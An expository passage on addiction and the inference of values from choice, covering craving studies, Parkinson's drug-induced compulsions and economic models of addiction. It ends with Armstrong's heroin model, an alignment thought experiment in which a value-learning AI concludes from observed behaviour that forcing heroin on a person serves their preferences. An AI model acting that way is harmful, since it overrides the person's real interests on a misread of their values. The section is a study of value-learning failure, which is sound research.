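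If wanting and liking can separate, the inference from choices to values has an unknown in it. Take the person from the softmax example who chose heroin over a meal 90% of the time. An observer who set the rationality parameter at 1 inferred that heroin was better by 2.2. Suppose instead that the pull of heroin is the sum of its pleasure $v_{\text{heroin}}$ and some extra wanting $w$ that sensitisation has added:

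$$v_{\text{heroin}} + w - v_{\text{meal}} = 2.2.$$

If $w$ is 0, heroin gives more pleasure than the meal by 2.2. If $w$ is 3, the meal gives more pleasure by 0.8. The person chooses heroin equally often in both cases. (Pleasure is not the whole of what people value, but the same difficulty arises for anything else that one might put in place of $v$.)

In an extreme case of wanting without liking, researchers made rats seek out a rod that gave painful shocks. Whenever a rat met the rod, they engaged its wanting system by stimulating its amygdala. A normal rat avoids the rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge think that a few human addictions may also involve wanting something without liking it at all, but the main evidence that this is possible comes from the rats.

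Another explanation is that drug-taking is a habit, an automatic response that no longer depends on what the person wants, which would make it poor evidence of values for a different reason. Habit could explain why a smoker lights a cigarette without noticing, but not how a heroin user raises money, finds a dealer and negotiates a price, often in new circumstances each day. Robinson and Berridge cite this ingenuity as evidence that addicted people are highly motivated. If they are right, skill and planning in getting a drug don't show that the person approves of pursuing it.

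### How craving changes the price of a dose

Badger and colleagues (2007) measured how much craving affects what people will give up for an opioid. According to *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007), they followed 13 heroin users for eight weeks. All were abstaining with the help of buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe as a substitute for heroin. The researchers offered them real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine in five days, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The patients sometimes chose just before their regular dose, when they were craving it, and sometimes just after.

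The median patient valued the extra dose at $60 when craving and at $35 when satisfied, even though the dose was the same and would arrive at the same point in the treatment schedule, when the patient would be short of the drug. If the alternative had been $50, a patient with these valuations would have chosen the extra dose when asked before the regular dose, and the money when asked shortly after it. An economist who inferred the patient's ranking from only one of these choices would predict the other incorrectly.

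Becker and Murphy's model allows a dose to be worth more to someone in withdrawal, but it cannot easily explain why a patient's present craving affects the value of a dose five days away. A person with perfect foresight would know how deprived they would be then and would give the same answer on both occasions. Thirteen people are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the experiment tests foresight more directly than anything in the cigarette data.

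When the researchers offered craving patients an immediate extra dose, the median valuation rose from $35 to $75. They concluded that satisfied patients underestimate how strongly they will want the drug later. As a prediction of behaviour, $35 is too low. But if craving inflates the price that people will pay, $35 could still be a better measure than $75 of what the dose contributes to the patient's life. The experiment shows that the two valuations differ, but not which of them is mistaken.

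The result also weakens the inference from first use, the most informative choice in the model of rational addiction. These patients had long experience of heroin withdrawal and had been craving only minutes earlier, but they still gave a low figure once the craving had passed. Someone who has never been addicted is probably even worse at predicting how much they would value the drug while craving it.

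Craving may also change how much people care about the future in general. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues studied buprenorphine patients and found that they discounted both delayed heroin and delayed money more steeply when they were short of the drug. Since the effect extended to money, it cannot be only a stronger taste for opioids. This makes it harder for an economist to infer the harm of addiction from a purchase, because the calculation depends on the buyer's discount factor, which seems to differ before and after a dose.

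Craving depends on more than the time since the last dose. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Robinson and Berridge explain this by the cabin's association with not smoking. The attendants' preference for cigarettes would therefore look weaker if measured mid-flight than at the arrivals gate, although their need for nicotine may be much the same.

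### When a prescribed drug causes gambling

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, which causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. These patients resemble the person whom somebody else injects with heroin, because they took the drug to move more easily and it appears to have given them a new goal.

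Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients for four such disorders. According to MDedge, they found the following rates.

| Current disorder | Patients on an agonist | Patients not on one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |

NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that the researchers interviewed patients chosen at random from scheduled clinic visits. A manufacturer supported the work. The sample is large, but a survey taken at one moment cannot establish that the drug caused the difference. For example, doctors might prescribe agonists more often to younger patients, who might gamble more anyway.

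Other studies make it more likely that the drug is the cause. Newly diagnosed patients who have not taken medication look much like healthy people. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* reports gambling symptoms in 1.2% of 168 untreated patients and 0.7% of 143 healthy controls, or about two patients and one control. In Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found impulse disorders in 15.4% of patients taking agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them, and the rate among agonist users rose over the next two years. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found that the risk increased with the dose.

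Patients' history and personality also play a part. In the Spanish study, patients with these disorders were more likely to have had impulse problems before, or to have an impulsive personality. For some of them, the agonist may have strengthened an existing taste and weakened whatever had kept it in check. If so, dividing their preferences into their own and those the drug caused would be too simple.

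There is less evidence about what happens when patients stop taking the agonist. In a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of these behaviours were more common among people taking agonists than among people who had stopped. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, list withdrawing the agonist, whenever possible, among the treatments. They describe a man who, after he started taking the agonist ropinirole, maimed and killed dozens of cats and was arrested. He stopped the attacks after he came off the drug. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, found only four earlier reports on how often these behaviours go away or persist. Some patients also resist giving up the agonist or have withdrawal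 symptoms when they do, according to the 2026 review *Parkinson's Disease*.

Suppose that a patient gambles while taking the agonist and stops once off it. Each set of choices may be consistent. Even off the drug, the patient still has Parkinson's disease, which can itself reduce motivation. Robinson and Berridge report that unmedicated patients are less prone than other people to drug abuse and behavioural addictions. The patient's dopamine system is not working normally in either case, so we need other evidence, such as how the patient lived before the illness, to treat one set of choices as the true one.

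Asking patients may not solve the problem, because their answers may also depend on the drug. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that many patients do not consider the behaviour a problem, and that their accounts often differ from those of their spouses. Some patients, however, hide the behaviour out of shame, which suggests that they disapprove of it.

### Payments, prices and quitting

Drug users often respond strongly to changes in rewards, which they would not do if they could not help what they did. In contingency management, clinics reward patients for proof of abstinence, usually a clean urine sample. In a three-month trial with cocaine and heroin users on buprenorphine, the reward grew with each consecutive clean sample, and patients produced significantly more clean samples. Because the reward grows, patients who lapse also lose more the longer they have abstained.

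Smokers also cut back when prices rise, as Becker, Grossman and Murphy found in American cigarette sales. Heroin sales leave no comparable public record, but researchers can vary how much money people give up for an opioid in the laboratory. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let volunteers work for morphine or for money. When the payment rose to $2 per completed round of work, the volunteers worked less for the smallest dose that had previously motivated them, but no less for the largest.

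The neuroscientist Carl Hart found the same pattern with crack cocaine. In his account, which Healthcare Economist quotes, users living in a hospital could choose between another dose and $5, paid when they left. They usually chose the dose if it was fairly high, but were more likely to take the money if it was small. Hart concluded that they "made rational economic decisions" when they had an alternative.

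These experiments show that drug users compare the drug with other things. They are weaker evidence that users value the drug as much as what they give up for it. Choosing a large dose over $5 shows that a person wanted the dose more than the money at that moment. It would show this even if half of that desire were one the person would rather not have.

Lee Robins followed up soldiers who had been addicted in Vietnam and found that most recovered after they came home. Many civilians who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties also stop on their own by their thirties or forties. This seems to contradict any view that addicted people are unable to stop.

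However, the veterans' recovery has at least two explanations. Heroin had been easy to get in Vietnam, while at home it was harder to find and the soldiers had more to lose by using it, so they may have responded to different incentives and alternatives. They had also left behind the cues that would have triggered craving. Both changes happened when the soldiers returned home, so the high rate of recovery doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

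### The dispute over compulsion

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues from evidence of this sort that addiction is a choice that works like other choices. He thinks an addicted person chooses badly because immediate rewards outweigh long-term gains, as they do for most people some of the time. In a review of his argument, Lewis (2011) thinks Heyman is wrong to reject explanations from neuroscience. Heyman suspects that these explanations make drug use look involuntary, but Lewis replies that they can explain how a person comes to choose badly, for instance because repeated use has made drug cues stand out more.

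Pickard (2024) questions whether craving is irresistible. Most people have wanted something so much that they acted rashly or broke a resolution, and they would not say afterwards that they could not have resisted. In earlier work Pickard argued that people with other psychiatric problems often use drugs to relieve severe distress. In those cases, their drug use is evidence that they value relief. An observer who concluded that such a person valued heroin for its own sake, and supplied more of it, would have misunderstood why they bought it.

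Robinson and Berridge agree that addicted people can resist at times, respond to incentives and often choose when to take the drug. Nothing forces it on them the way a strong wind, in Aristotle's example, might carry a man off. But they still want to call some addiction compulsive, because an intense craving "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". They compare it to starvation. A starving person dreams about food and finds it almost irresistible, but could still refuse a particular meal.

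After these concessions, the two sides disagree less about what drug users do than about what to call it. Users' response to prices is evidence that their drug use is not involuntary, but it doesn't rule out a distorted choice. In *Out of Control* (1996), Loewenstein quotes a similar concession from the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein, that a decision to use, however vague, always comes before a relapse. The philosopher Richard Holton and Berridge take a middle position. They argue that addictive drugs create desires that can persist even when people believe the drug is worthless, but that people keep some capacity for self-control, so quitting is difficult but possible.

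Robinson and Berridge suggest that many people who stop taking drugs on their own may never have become strongly sensitised. That might well be true, but if failure to quit were the only sign of sensitisation, no amount of quitting could count against the theory. They need an independent measure of sensitisation. Brain scans offer one, since some studies find that people whose dopamine circuits react more strongly to drug cues are more likely to relapse. But an observer cannot tell from a difference in risk between groups whether a particular purchase came from sensitised wanting.

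If people can usually resist a craving, an observer should count their refusals as well as their purchases. Suppose that someone trying to stay off heroin meets 50 temptations in a year and has a 95% chance of resisting each one, independently of the others. The chance of resisting all of them is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. This person will very probably relapse, and a relapse may become a binge of many doses, but they will still refuse heroin about 47 times out of 50. Purchase records leave out those refusals, so an economist who relied on them would see only the times the person bought heroin.

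How much a drug purchase reveals about values therefore depends a good deal on who is buying and when. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. For the majority who don't, using heroin may be no worse as evidence of their values than other people's drinking. When an addicted person is craving, a purchase still shows what they will give up for a dose at that moment, but an unknown part of that willingness comes from wanting that they may not endorse. Their choices at calmer times are less distorted, although the buprenorphine patients show that people misjudge craving when they aren't feeling it. The same user may pay for heroin in the evening and the next morning sign a commitment contract that fines them for using it.

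## Drug use as present bias, mistake or temptation

Someone following Becker and Murphy's lifetime plan seems to have no reason to sign a contract that fines them for using heroin. If they plan to abstain, the fine adds nothing, and if they plan to use, it only costs them money. Economists have explained such contracts by proposing that people give extra weight to the present, that cues make them act against their own preferences, or that resisting temptation takes effort. These explanations fit much the same purchases as rational addiction does, but they differ on whether the purchases were good for the buyer.

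### Present bias

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), keep Becker and Murphy's account of how past use affects present enjoyment and change only how the person discounts the future. At time $t$ a smoker maximises

$$U_t + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T-t} \delta^i\, U_{t+i},$$

where $U_t$ is utility in period $t$, $T$ is the last period, and $\delta$ is an ordinary discount factor. The present-bias factor $\beta$ is below 1 and shrinks everything that comes after today. Between today and tomorrow the smoker discounts by $\beta\delta$, but between any two later days only by $\delta$. They are therefore fairly patient about next month until next month arrives.

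In the two-period example, a first use is worth 11 rather than 10 now but lowers the best level available afterwards from 11 to 9. An economist can ask two people whether they prefer to use the drug, both at the time of the choice and one period earlier. One person is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.4 and no present bias. The other is present-biased, with $\beta = 0.4$, but otherwise does not discount.

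| | Value of starting | Value of waiting | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person, at the time | 14.6 | 14.4 | Start |
| Present-biased person, at the time | 14.6 | 14.4 | Start |
| Impatient person, one period earlier | 5.84 | 5.76 | Start |
| Present-biased person, one period earlier | 8 | 8.4 | Wait |

At the time of the choice, the two people value the options identically. One period earlier, both periods of drug use are still in the future, so $\beta$ shrinks them equally and the present-biased person compares 20 with 21. They therefore plan to wait, but do not wait when the time comes.

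Gruber and Köszegi measure each person's welfare by these long-run preferences, leaving $\beta$ out. By this measure, the present-biased person loses 1 by starting and the impatient person gains 0.2. Suppose the government puts a tax worth 0.3 units of utility on each use and hands the revenue back. Before the refund, the value of starting falls to 14.18 and the value of waiting to 14.28 for both people, so both wait. Their responses would look the same in sales figures, but the tax has made the present-biased person better off by 1 and the impatient person worse off by 0.2.

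An observer can tell the two apart by their earlier plans or by their commitments. A present-biased person who knows about their weakness (Gruber and Köszegi call such people sophisticated) would give up as much as 0.4 units a period in advance to have someone stop them from starting. The impatient person would give up nothing for this. A naive person, who is present-biased without knowing it, would also give up nothing, because they expect to wait anyway.

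Gruber and Köszegi distinguish commitments from other aids to quitting. A nicotine patch makes not smoking less unpleasant, so a person with a consistent plan might well buy one. A bet with a friend makes smoking worse, which is useful only to someone who expects to smoke against their present wishes. In one study they cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit.

There is also evidence of naivety. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but of those, only 31% had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to stop were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue. The average smoker tries to quit about once every eight and a half months, and over half of serious attempts fail within a week. Gruber and Köszegi accept that some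 of these smokers might be experimenting to find out how hard quitting is, though that would not easily explain why they try so many times.

Gruber and Köszegi also produced better evidence of foresight than the earlier cigarette studies. Smokers can rarely know next year's price, since American states enacted only 8 of 160 tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year ahead. So Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months between a state passing a tax increase and the increase taking effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months, presumably because people stocked up, but birth records, which note how much the mother smokes, showed that women were smoking less. This counts against theories in which smokers ignore the future. Rational addiction and present bias both predict it, so it does not favour one over the other, and the estimate was too imprecise to recover $\beta$. Piccoli and Tiezzi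 designed their later Russian study to detect present bias, but they could not rule out that adult smokers had none.

Even a small present bias has large consequences for policy. Gruber and Köszegi estimate that each pack costs the smoker $30.45 through earlier death alone. With a monthly $\beta$ of 0.9, a smoker neglects a tenth of that, or about $3.05. The best tax is somewhat lower, because sophisticated smokers already smoke less today to curb their smoking tomorrow. If the stock of past smoking decays by 60% a month and each unit of it adds 0.7 units to current smoking, Gruber and Köszegi's formula gives a tax of $1.70. Across the values they consider plausible, the tax is at least about a dollar a pack, on top of any tax for harm to others.

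Gruber and Köszegi justify using the smoker's long-run preferences, rather than the ones the smoker has while holding the cigarette, by arguing that a smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would use the long-run ones. That is true, but a smoker voting on a tax that starts in the next five minutes might not. Gruber and Köszegi have a better argument for a small tax, which is that it benefits the smoker according to the preferences they have at every moment. Today's smoker loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less, since they were close to indifferent about the last puff, and they already want to smoke less later. Justifying a larger tax does require favoring the long-run preferences.

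### Cue-triggered mistakes

The present-biased smoker does what they most want at the moment of lighting up, but some addicted people say they knew they were making a mistake while they were making it. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) models addiction using three premises: drug use among addicts is frequently a mistake, experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger mistaken use, and addicts understand this about themselves and try to manage it.

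In the model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the cold mode, they consider every option and its consequences, including the effect on their later behaviour, and choose what they prefer. In the hot mode, they use the drug whatever their preferences are. The chance of entering the hot mode depends on the person's history of use, which Bernheim and Rangel call the addictive state. It also depends on how they live, since they encounter more cues in a bar than in a living room.

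In simplified form, someone in addictive state $s$ chooses a way of life $a$ and a plan $x$ (use or abstain) to achieve

$$V(s) = \max_{a,\,x}\Big\{ p(a,s)\big[w(a,\text{use},s) + \delta V(s_{\text{use}})\big] + \big(1-p(a,s)\big)\big[w(a,x,s) + \delta V(s_x)\big]\Big\}.$$

$p$ is the chance of the hot mode, $w$ is well-being in the current period, and $s_{\text{use}}$ and $s_x$ are the states that follow. The plan $x$ appears only in the second bracket because it has no effect in the hot mode. But $w$ is the same function in both brackets. The person has one set of preferences throughout and sometimes fails to act on it, so Bernheim and Rangel can measure welfare by $V$ without choosing between an earlier self and a later one.

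Past use does harm partly by raising $p$. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports simulations with 51 addictive states and periods of about a week. A person who uses the drug in a given week has a 5% chance of moving up a state, and one who abstains has a 5% chance of moving down. Someone who used every week would climb between two and three states a year on average. Each step up makes the hot mode more likely and lowers health and income. Cues get their power from past use, so a first dose is chosen in the cold mode, and a person may take it knowing the risk.

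Later doses are harder to interpret. Consider again the person who takes heroin over a meal 90% of the time. If they take it with probability $q$ when in the cold mode, then

$$0.9 = p + (1-p)\,q.$$

With $p = 0$, all the choices are deliberate and $q$ is 0.9. With $p = 0.8$, $q$ is 0.5, so under the softmax rule the person is indifferent between heroin and the meal. With $p = 0.9$, $q$ is 0, so they never choose heroin when thinking clearly. A hot-mode purchase would have happened whatever heroin was worth to them, so it is no evidence of that value. An economist who counts it as evidence of preference will overestimate how much they prefer heroin.

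The way people in the cold mode prepare for the hot one does reveal their preferences. They move to a different neighbourhood, check into a locked clinic, or take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, point out that on the rational model a patient should like a clinic better if it supplied the drug on request. They also report that in 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day to try to quit, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months.

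Bernheim and Rangel's policy conclusions are quite unlike Gruber and Köszegi's. A tax can discourage cold-mode use, but a person in the hot mode buys the drug anyway and has less left for food and rent. If people take a drug mostly in the hot mode, the tax falls on those who are already badly off and does little to change their behaviour. Bernheim and Rangel even find circumstances in which the government should subsidise a drug that people use too much, and in which a criminal ban might still be better than a tax. They favour measures that help people carry out their cold-mode plans, such as support for treatment, limits on advertising, and counter-cues that remind people of the consequences.

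### Temptation

In both of these models, some of a person's choices count as bad for them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2007), in *Harmful Addiction*, try to explain the same behaviour without making that judgement. They assume that people have preferences about the set of options they will face, which economists call a menu, as well as about the options themselves. In standard theory an extra item on a menu can never hurt, since one can ignore it, but in Gul and Pesendorfer's model it can.

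The value of a menu $z$ to someone whose past use is $s$ is

$$W(s,z) = \max_{x \in z}\big[u(x) + \sigma(s)\,v(x)\big] - \max_{y \in z}\,\sigma(s)\,v(y).$$

The function $u$ is commitment utility, which ranks each option as if it were the only one on the menu. Here it includes the option's future consequences. The function $v$ measures how tempting an option is, and $\sigma(s)$ is the strength of temptation given past use. A person who picks $x$ when $y$ is the most tempting option on the menu bears a self-control cost of $\sigma(s)[v(y) - v(x)]$, which is zero if they give in and pick $y$.

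Suppose abstaining tonight has a commitment utility of 10 and no temptation, while smoking has a commitment utility of 7. The temptation of a cigarette, $\sigma v$, is 2 for an occasional smoker and 5 for a heavy smoker.

| | No cigarettes available | Cigarettes available | Available, with a tax worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional smoker | Abstains, 10 | Abstains, 10 − 2 = 8 | Abstains, 10 − 2 = 8 |
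| Heavy smoker | Abstains, 10 | Smokes, 7 + 5 − 5 = 7 | Abstains, 10 − 5 = 5 |

The occasional smoker resists, because 10 is more than 7 + 2, but would still give up as much as 2 to have the cigarettes out of the house. The heavy smoker gives in, because 7 + 5 is more than 10. Gul and Pesendorfer call a choice compulsive if the person would have chosen differently had they been able to commit themselves, so only the heavy smoker's choice is compulsive here. They call a drug addictive if taking more of it makes a person compulsive in more situations, and they prove that this is equivalent to $\sigma$ rising with past use. These definitions compare a person's behaviour only with their own behaviour under other circumstances, so no doctor or economist has to say what the person ought to consume.

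Gul and Pesendorfer also tie welfare to choice. Suppose a heavy smoker throws away the last pack on Monday, then accepts a cigarette from a friend on Tuesday. On their account, the two choices don't conflict. Monday's choice shows that the smoker prefers an evening without cigarettes available to an evening with them, and Tuesday's shows that, once cigarettes are available, the smoker finds resisting not worth the effort. The smoker made no mistake, but the friend did harm by making a cigarette available. Someone who believes in a series of separate selves might defend the friend by saying that Tuesday's smoker wanted the cigarette, but Gul and Pesendorfer find this defence hard to take seriously.

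Their most surprising result is about taxes. In the last column of the table, the tax stops the heavy smoker from smoking and lowers their welfare from 7 to 5. They can still afford a cigarette, so the temptation is as strong as before, and now they have to fight it. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a tax which leaves the most tempting option affordable never improves the consumer's welfare, even after allowing for weaker temptation in the future. A ban that really removes the drug takes both smokers to 10. (The proof for bans assumes that people would take none of the drug if they could commit themselves.)

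A fall in drug use is therefore a poor sign of whether a policy has helped. In their model, cheaper rehabilitation makes addicts better off, even though some binge just before checking in. A limit on the maximum dose can lead people who were already below it to take more, because they have less temptation to fear later.

Some of this depends on Gul and Pesendorfer's assumption that only present drug use is tempting. They acknowledge that a tax can help under a more general specification. Their model also assumes that past use hurts people only by making temptation stronger, so a patient locked in a clinic without access to drugs is no worse off for having used before. This leaves out withdrawal and much illness. They agree that equating welfare with choice makes no sense for naive people, who turn down commitments because they wrongly expect to behave well. The high-school seniors seem to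 be naive in this way.

### Four accounts of one smoker

A woman who smokes a pack a day might cut down a little when she hears that the cigarette tax is going up, pay to join a programme that fines her for smoking, and then relapse at a party within a week.

| | What counts as her welfare | Was the cigarette at the party good for her? | Policy supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | Her lifetime plan, at her own rate of discounting | Yes, or she would not have smoked it | Tax only for harm to others |
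| Present bias | Her long-run preferences, without extra weight on the present | Not if the later harm outweighs the pleasure at her long-run rate | A further tax of a dollar or more a pack |
| Cue-triggered mistake | The preferences she acts on in the cold mode | Not if she had planned to abstain and the party triggered the hot mode | Treatment and fewer cues; taxes may backfire |
| Temptation | Her choices among menus and from the menu she faces | Yes, given that cigarettes were there, but she would have been better off without them | Removing the drug, or voluntary commitment; no tax |

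Her response to the coming tax fits every row of the table. The fine is harder to explain as rational addiction, because it lowers the value of smoking without making abstaining easier. It could be a gesture to please her family, but people who repeatedly pay for penalties on themselves are probably not following a plan they endorse.

To separate present bias from temptation, an economist could look for people who pay to remove an option they would have resisted anyway. The occasional smoker in the menu example does this. A present-biased person would not, because they value a commitment only if it changes what they do. If patients chose locked wards in clinics to escape temptation, they should expect to crave less there. But Bernheim and Rangel report that many enter expecting to crave and wanting to control what they do about it. This fits a cue-triggered mistake better than temptation.

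Gul and Pesendorfer use opinion polls to defend their temptation model against Gruber and Köszegi's present-bias model. Smokers should vote for a higher tax that starts later under the present-bias model, but against it under the temptation model. When pollsters asked Connecticut voters in 2002 about a 61-cent increase, 66% of smokers opposed it and 32% supported it, while 19% of non-smokers opposed it and 78% supported it. This is some evidence for the temptation model, but naive present-biased smokers might also oppose the tax, since they expect to quit without it. Gruber and Mullainathan, however, found that smokers were happier after cigarette taxes had gone up. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that patients may also be happier some time after a painful operation that wasn't worth having, because the pain is over and only the benefit remains. This is a fair objection to surveys taken afterwards,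 although patients would give the same answers if the operation had been well worth it.

### Does calling drug use a mistake assume the conclusion?

Bernheim and Rangel define the hot mode as one in which people use the drug regardless of their preferences. The claim that hot-mode use reveals no preference therefore follows from the definition and is not a discovery. An economist who disapproved of churchgoing could similarly assume that church bells trigger a hot mode in which people attend regardless of their preferences. Gul and Pesendorfer's refusal to second-guess choices has an obvious appeal here, because it stops economists from relabelling whatever they dislike as a mistake.

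Bernheim and Rangel reply that neuroscience gives them independent grounds. They cite experiments, often on monkeys, in which a cue came a few seconds before a reward. At first the animals' dopamine system fired when the reward arrived. After some trials it fired at the cue instead, in proportion to the size of the reward. When experimenters then increased the reward, the system fired at the cue as before and again on delivery. The second response matched the size of the increase and continued until the system adjusted to the new reward. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the system forecasts near-term pleasure and that experience normally corrects its forecasts.

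Addictive drugs activate this system directly, regardless of how much the person enjoys them. The forecast therefore grows out of proportion to the pleasure that follows, and disappointment does not correct it. Bernheim and Rangel interpret the gap between wanting and liking this way. On their interpretation, the drug user resembles the buyer who paid for heroin and received chalk, because both act on a false forecast. But the drug user may know that the forecast is false and still want the drug.

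Nobody has shown that bells do this to churchgoers, though researchers could test whether they do. So the claim that some drug use is mistaken has empirical content. But the dopamine evidence concerns forecasts of pleasure. A man who drinks to stop thinking about a death may get exactly what he wanted, while enjoying the drink less than his dopamine system forecast. Calling his drink a mistake assumes that he was after pleasure, which recordings from monkeys can't show.

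The evidence also only loosely supports the assumption that people in the hot mode always use drugs. In 2002 Bernheim and Rangel attributed hot-mode use mainly to cues that fix a person's attention on the drug and the high. By 2005 they attributed it to exaggerated forecasts of pleasure. The hot mode worked the same way in both versions, so the assumption doesn't come from either account of the brain. Crack users in Carl Hart's experiments also often chose $5 over a small dose. They may have been in the cold mode when they chose the money, but if an economist can tell the mode only from what the person did, the reasoning is circular again.

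Knowing the mode would not tell us how to measure welfare either. In *A foundation for cue-triggered behavior*, a cold self and a hot self together determine what a person does, and welfare could be the cold self's utility or the combined total. An advertisement that pushes someone towards the hot state always harms them by the first measure, but not necessarily by the second.

Drug users' own accounts provide some evidence that does not depend on brain recordings. Bernheim and Rangel quote an account of a man who rushed out to find heroin, knowing as he did so that it was disastrous for him. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than regret the next morning, because he held the same view while craving as when calm. But many of the Parkinson's patients who developed compulsions on dopamine agonists saw nothing wrong with their behaviour.

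Even if an economist could identify every hot-mode purchase and delete it from the record, past use would still have shaped the remaining choices, though the person would have endorsed each of them at the time. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a dose adds more to well-being in a higher addictive state. A person who was injected with heroin by someone else may therefore choose more of it in the cold mode, and be right to, because they are now better off with the dose than without it. That choice does not show whether being addicted is better for them than never having had the injection.

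## The heroin model: learning values from behaviour the drug caused

To decide whether to inject someone with heroin, an AI system would need to know whether being addicted is better for that person than never having had the injection. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, built a small model of this decision in *Heroin model* (2016). The AI in the model resembles one in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and it treats the human's preferences as a historical fact that it cannot change. Armstrong argued that this AI could still inject the human as a result of learning more about how people behave.

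### The AI's decision before and after it learns

The AI can either force heroin on the human or leave them alone. The human then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, is indifferent, avoids it, or strongly avoids it. These responses hardly affect the human's utility, but Armstrong includes them because they reveal what the human prefers. In the model, a human injected with heroin desperately seeks more, while one left alone moderately avoids it.

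The AI considers 25 utility functions that the human might have. Each consists of two attitudes to heroin, one that applies if the AI forces it on the human and one that applies if it does not. Attitudes run from 2, for strongly preferring heroin, to −2, for strongly preferring to avoid it. Five of the functions are simple, with the same attitude in both cases, and the other twenty are compound. If the AI forces heroin on the human, the utility equals the attitude for that case. If it does not, the utility equals the other attitude with its sign reversed, because someone who dislikes heroin gains by not having it.

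| Utility | Attitude if forced | Attitude if left alone | Score for forcing | Score for leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, strongly likes heroin | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple, mildly dislikes it | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Simple, strongly dislikes it | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Compound, likes it only if forced | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

To learn from behaviour, the AI also needs an assumption about how people act on their utilities. Armstrong used the simplest one, that the human is rational. A human whose attitude is 2 in their current situation will always strongly seek heroin, one whose attitude is −1 will always moderately avoid it, and so on.

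The AI starts with a sensible prior. It considers simple utilities more likely than compound ones, and it has a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. Armstrong therefore gave a probability of 0.45 to each of the two simple utilities that dislike heroin, which leaves 0.1 for the other 23. Even if all of that 0.1 went to the simple utility that likes heroin most, the expected scores would be

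$$\text{forcing: } 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15,$$

$$\text{leaving alone: } 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15.$$

So forcing scores at most −1.15 and leaving the human alone scores at least 1.15. The AI leaves the human alone.

Now suppose that before deciding, the AI learns exactly how humans react to heroin. It could learn this without injecting anyone, by reading the medical records of people who were already addicted. It now knows that this human will desperately seek heroin after an injection and moderately avoid it otherwise. If the human is rational, their attitude must be 2 in the forced case and −1 in the other. Only the compound utility in the last row of the table fits. Forcing now scores 2 and leaving the human alone scores 1, so the AI forces heroin on them.

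### Why better prediction made the AI act worse

At first, the AI wrongly thought there was more than a 90% chance that a human injected with heroin would avoid the drug. It still made the right decision, because it relied on the common opinion that heroin is bad. Once it could predict the human's reactions perfectly, it no longer needed that opinion. If the prior spreads its remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 23 utilities (Armstrong doesn't specify the split), the compound utility started with a probability of about 0.4%. It ended at 100%, because each of the other 24 utilities, combined with the assumption of rationality, predicted something that does not happen.

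Replacing the extreme assumption of perfect rationality with one that allows for some human error would only delay the problem. Suppose that everyone the AI observes has the same utility, and that the AI expects people to act on it 80% of the time and otherwise to pick one of the four remaining responses at random. After seeing one injected person strongly seek heroin and one uninjected person moderately avoid it, the AI still treats the seeking as a probable error. It scores forcing heroin on people at about −0.58 and leaving them alone at 1.00. After two observations of each kind, the scores are 1.13 and 0.99, and the AI starts forcing heroin on people. Random errors would not keep going in the same direction, so an AI that can explain errors only as random will eventually conclude that the seeking was not an error.

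Armstrong attributed the failure to the AI's wrong assumption about how people act on their utilities. In his model, the injection overwrites the human's earlier values and makes anyone who receives it seek heroin desperately. An AI using this model would predict that an injected human seeks heroin with probability 1 under all 25 utilities. By Bayes' theorem, an observation that is equally probable under every candidate utility leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the seeking provides no information about what the human values.

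The human's behaviour when left alone is still informative, since nothing has interfered with it. It rules out every utility in which the attitude in that case is anything other than −1. One simple utility survives, with its prior probability of 0.45, along with four compound ones that have 0.1/23 each if the prior spreads the spare probability evenly. Forcing then scores

$$\frac{0.45(-1) + \frac{0.1}{23}(2 + 1 + 0 - 2)}{0.45 + 4 \cdot \frac{0.1}{23}} \approx -0.95.$$

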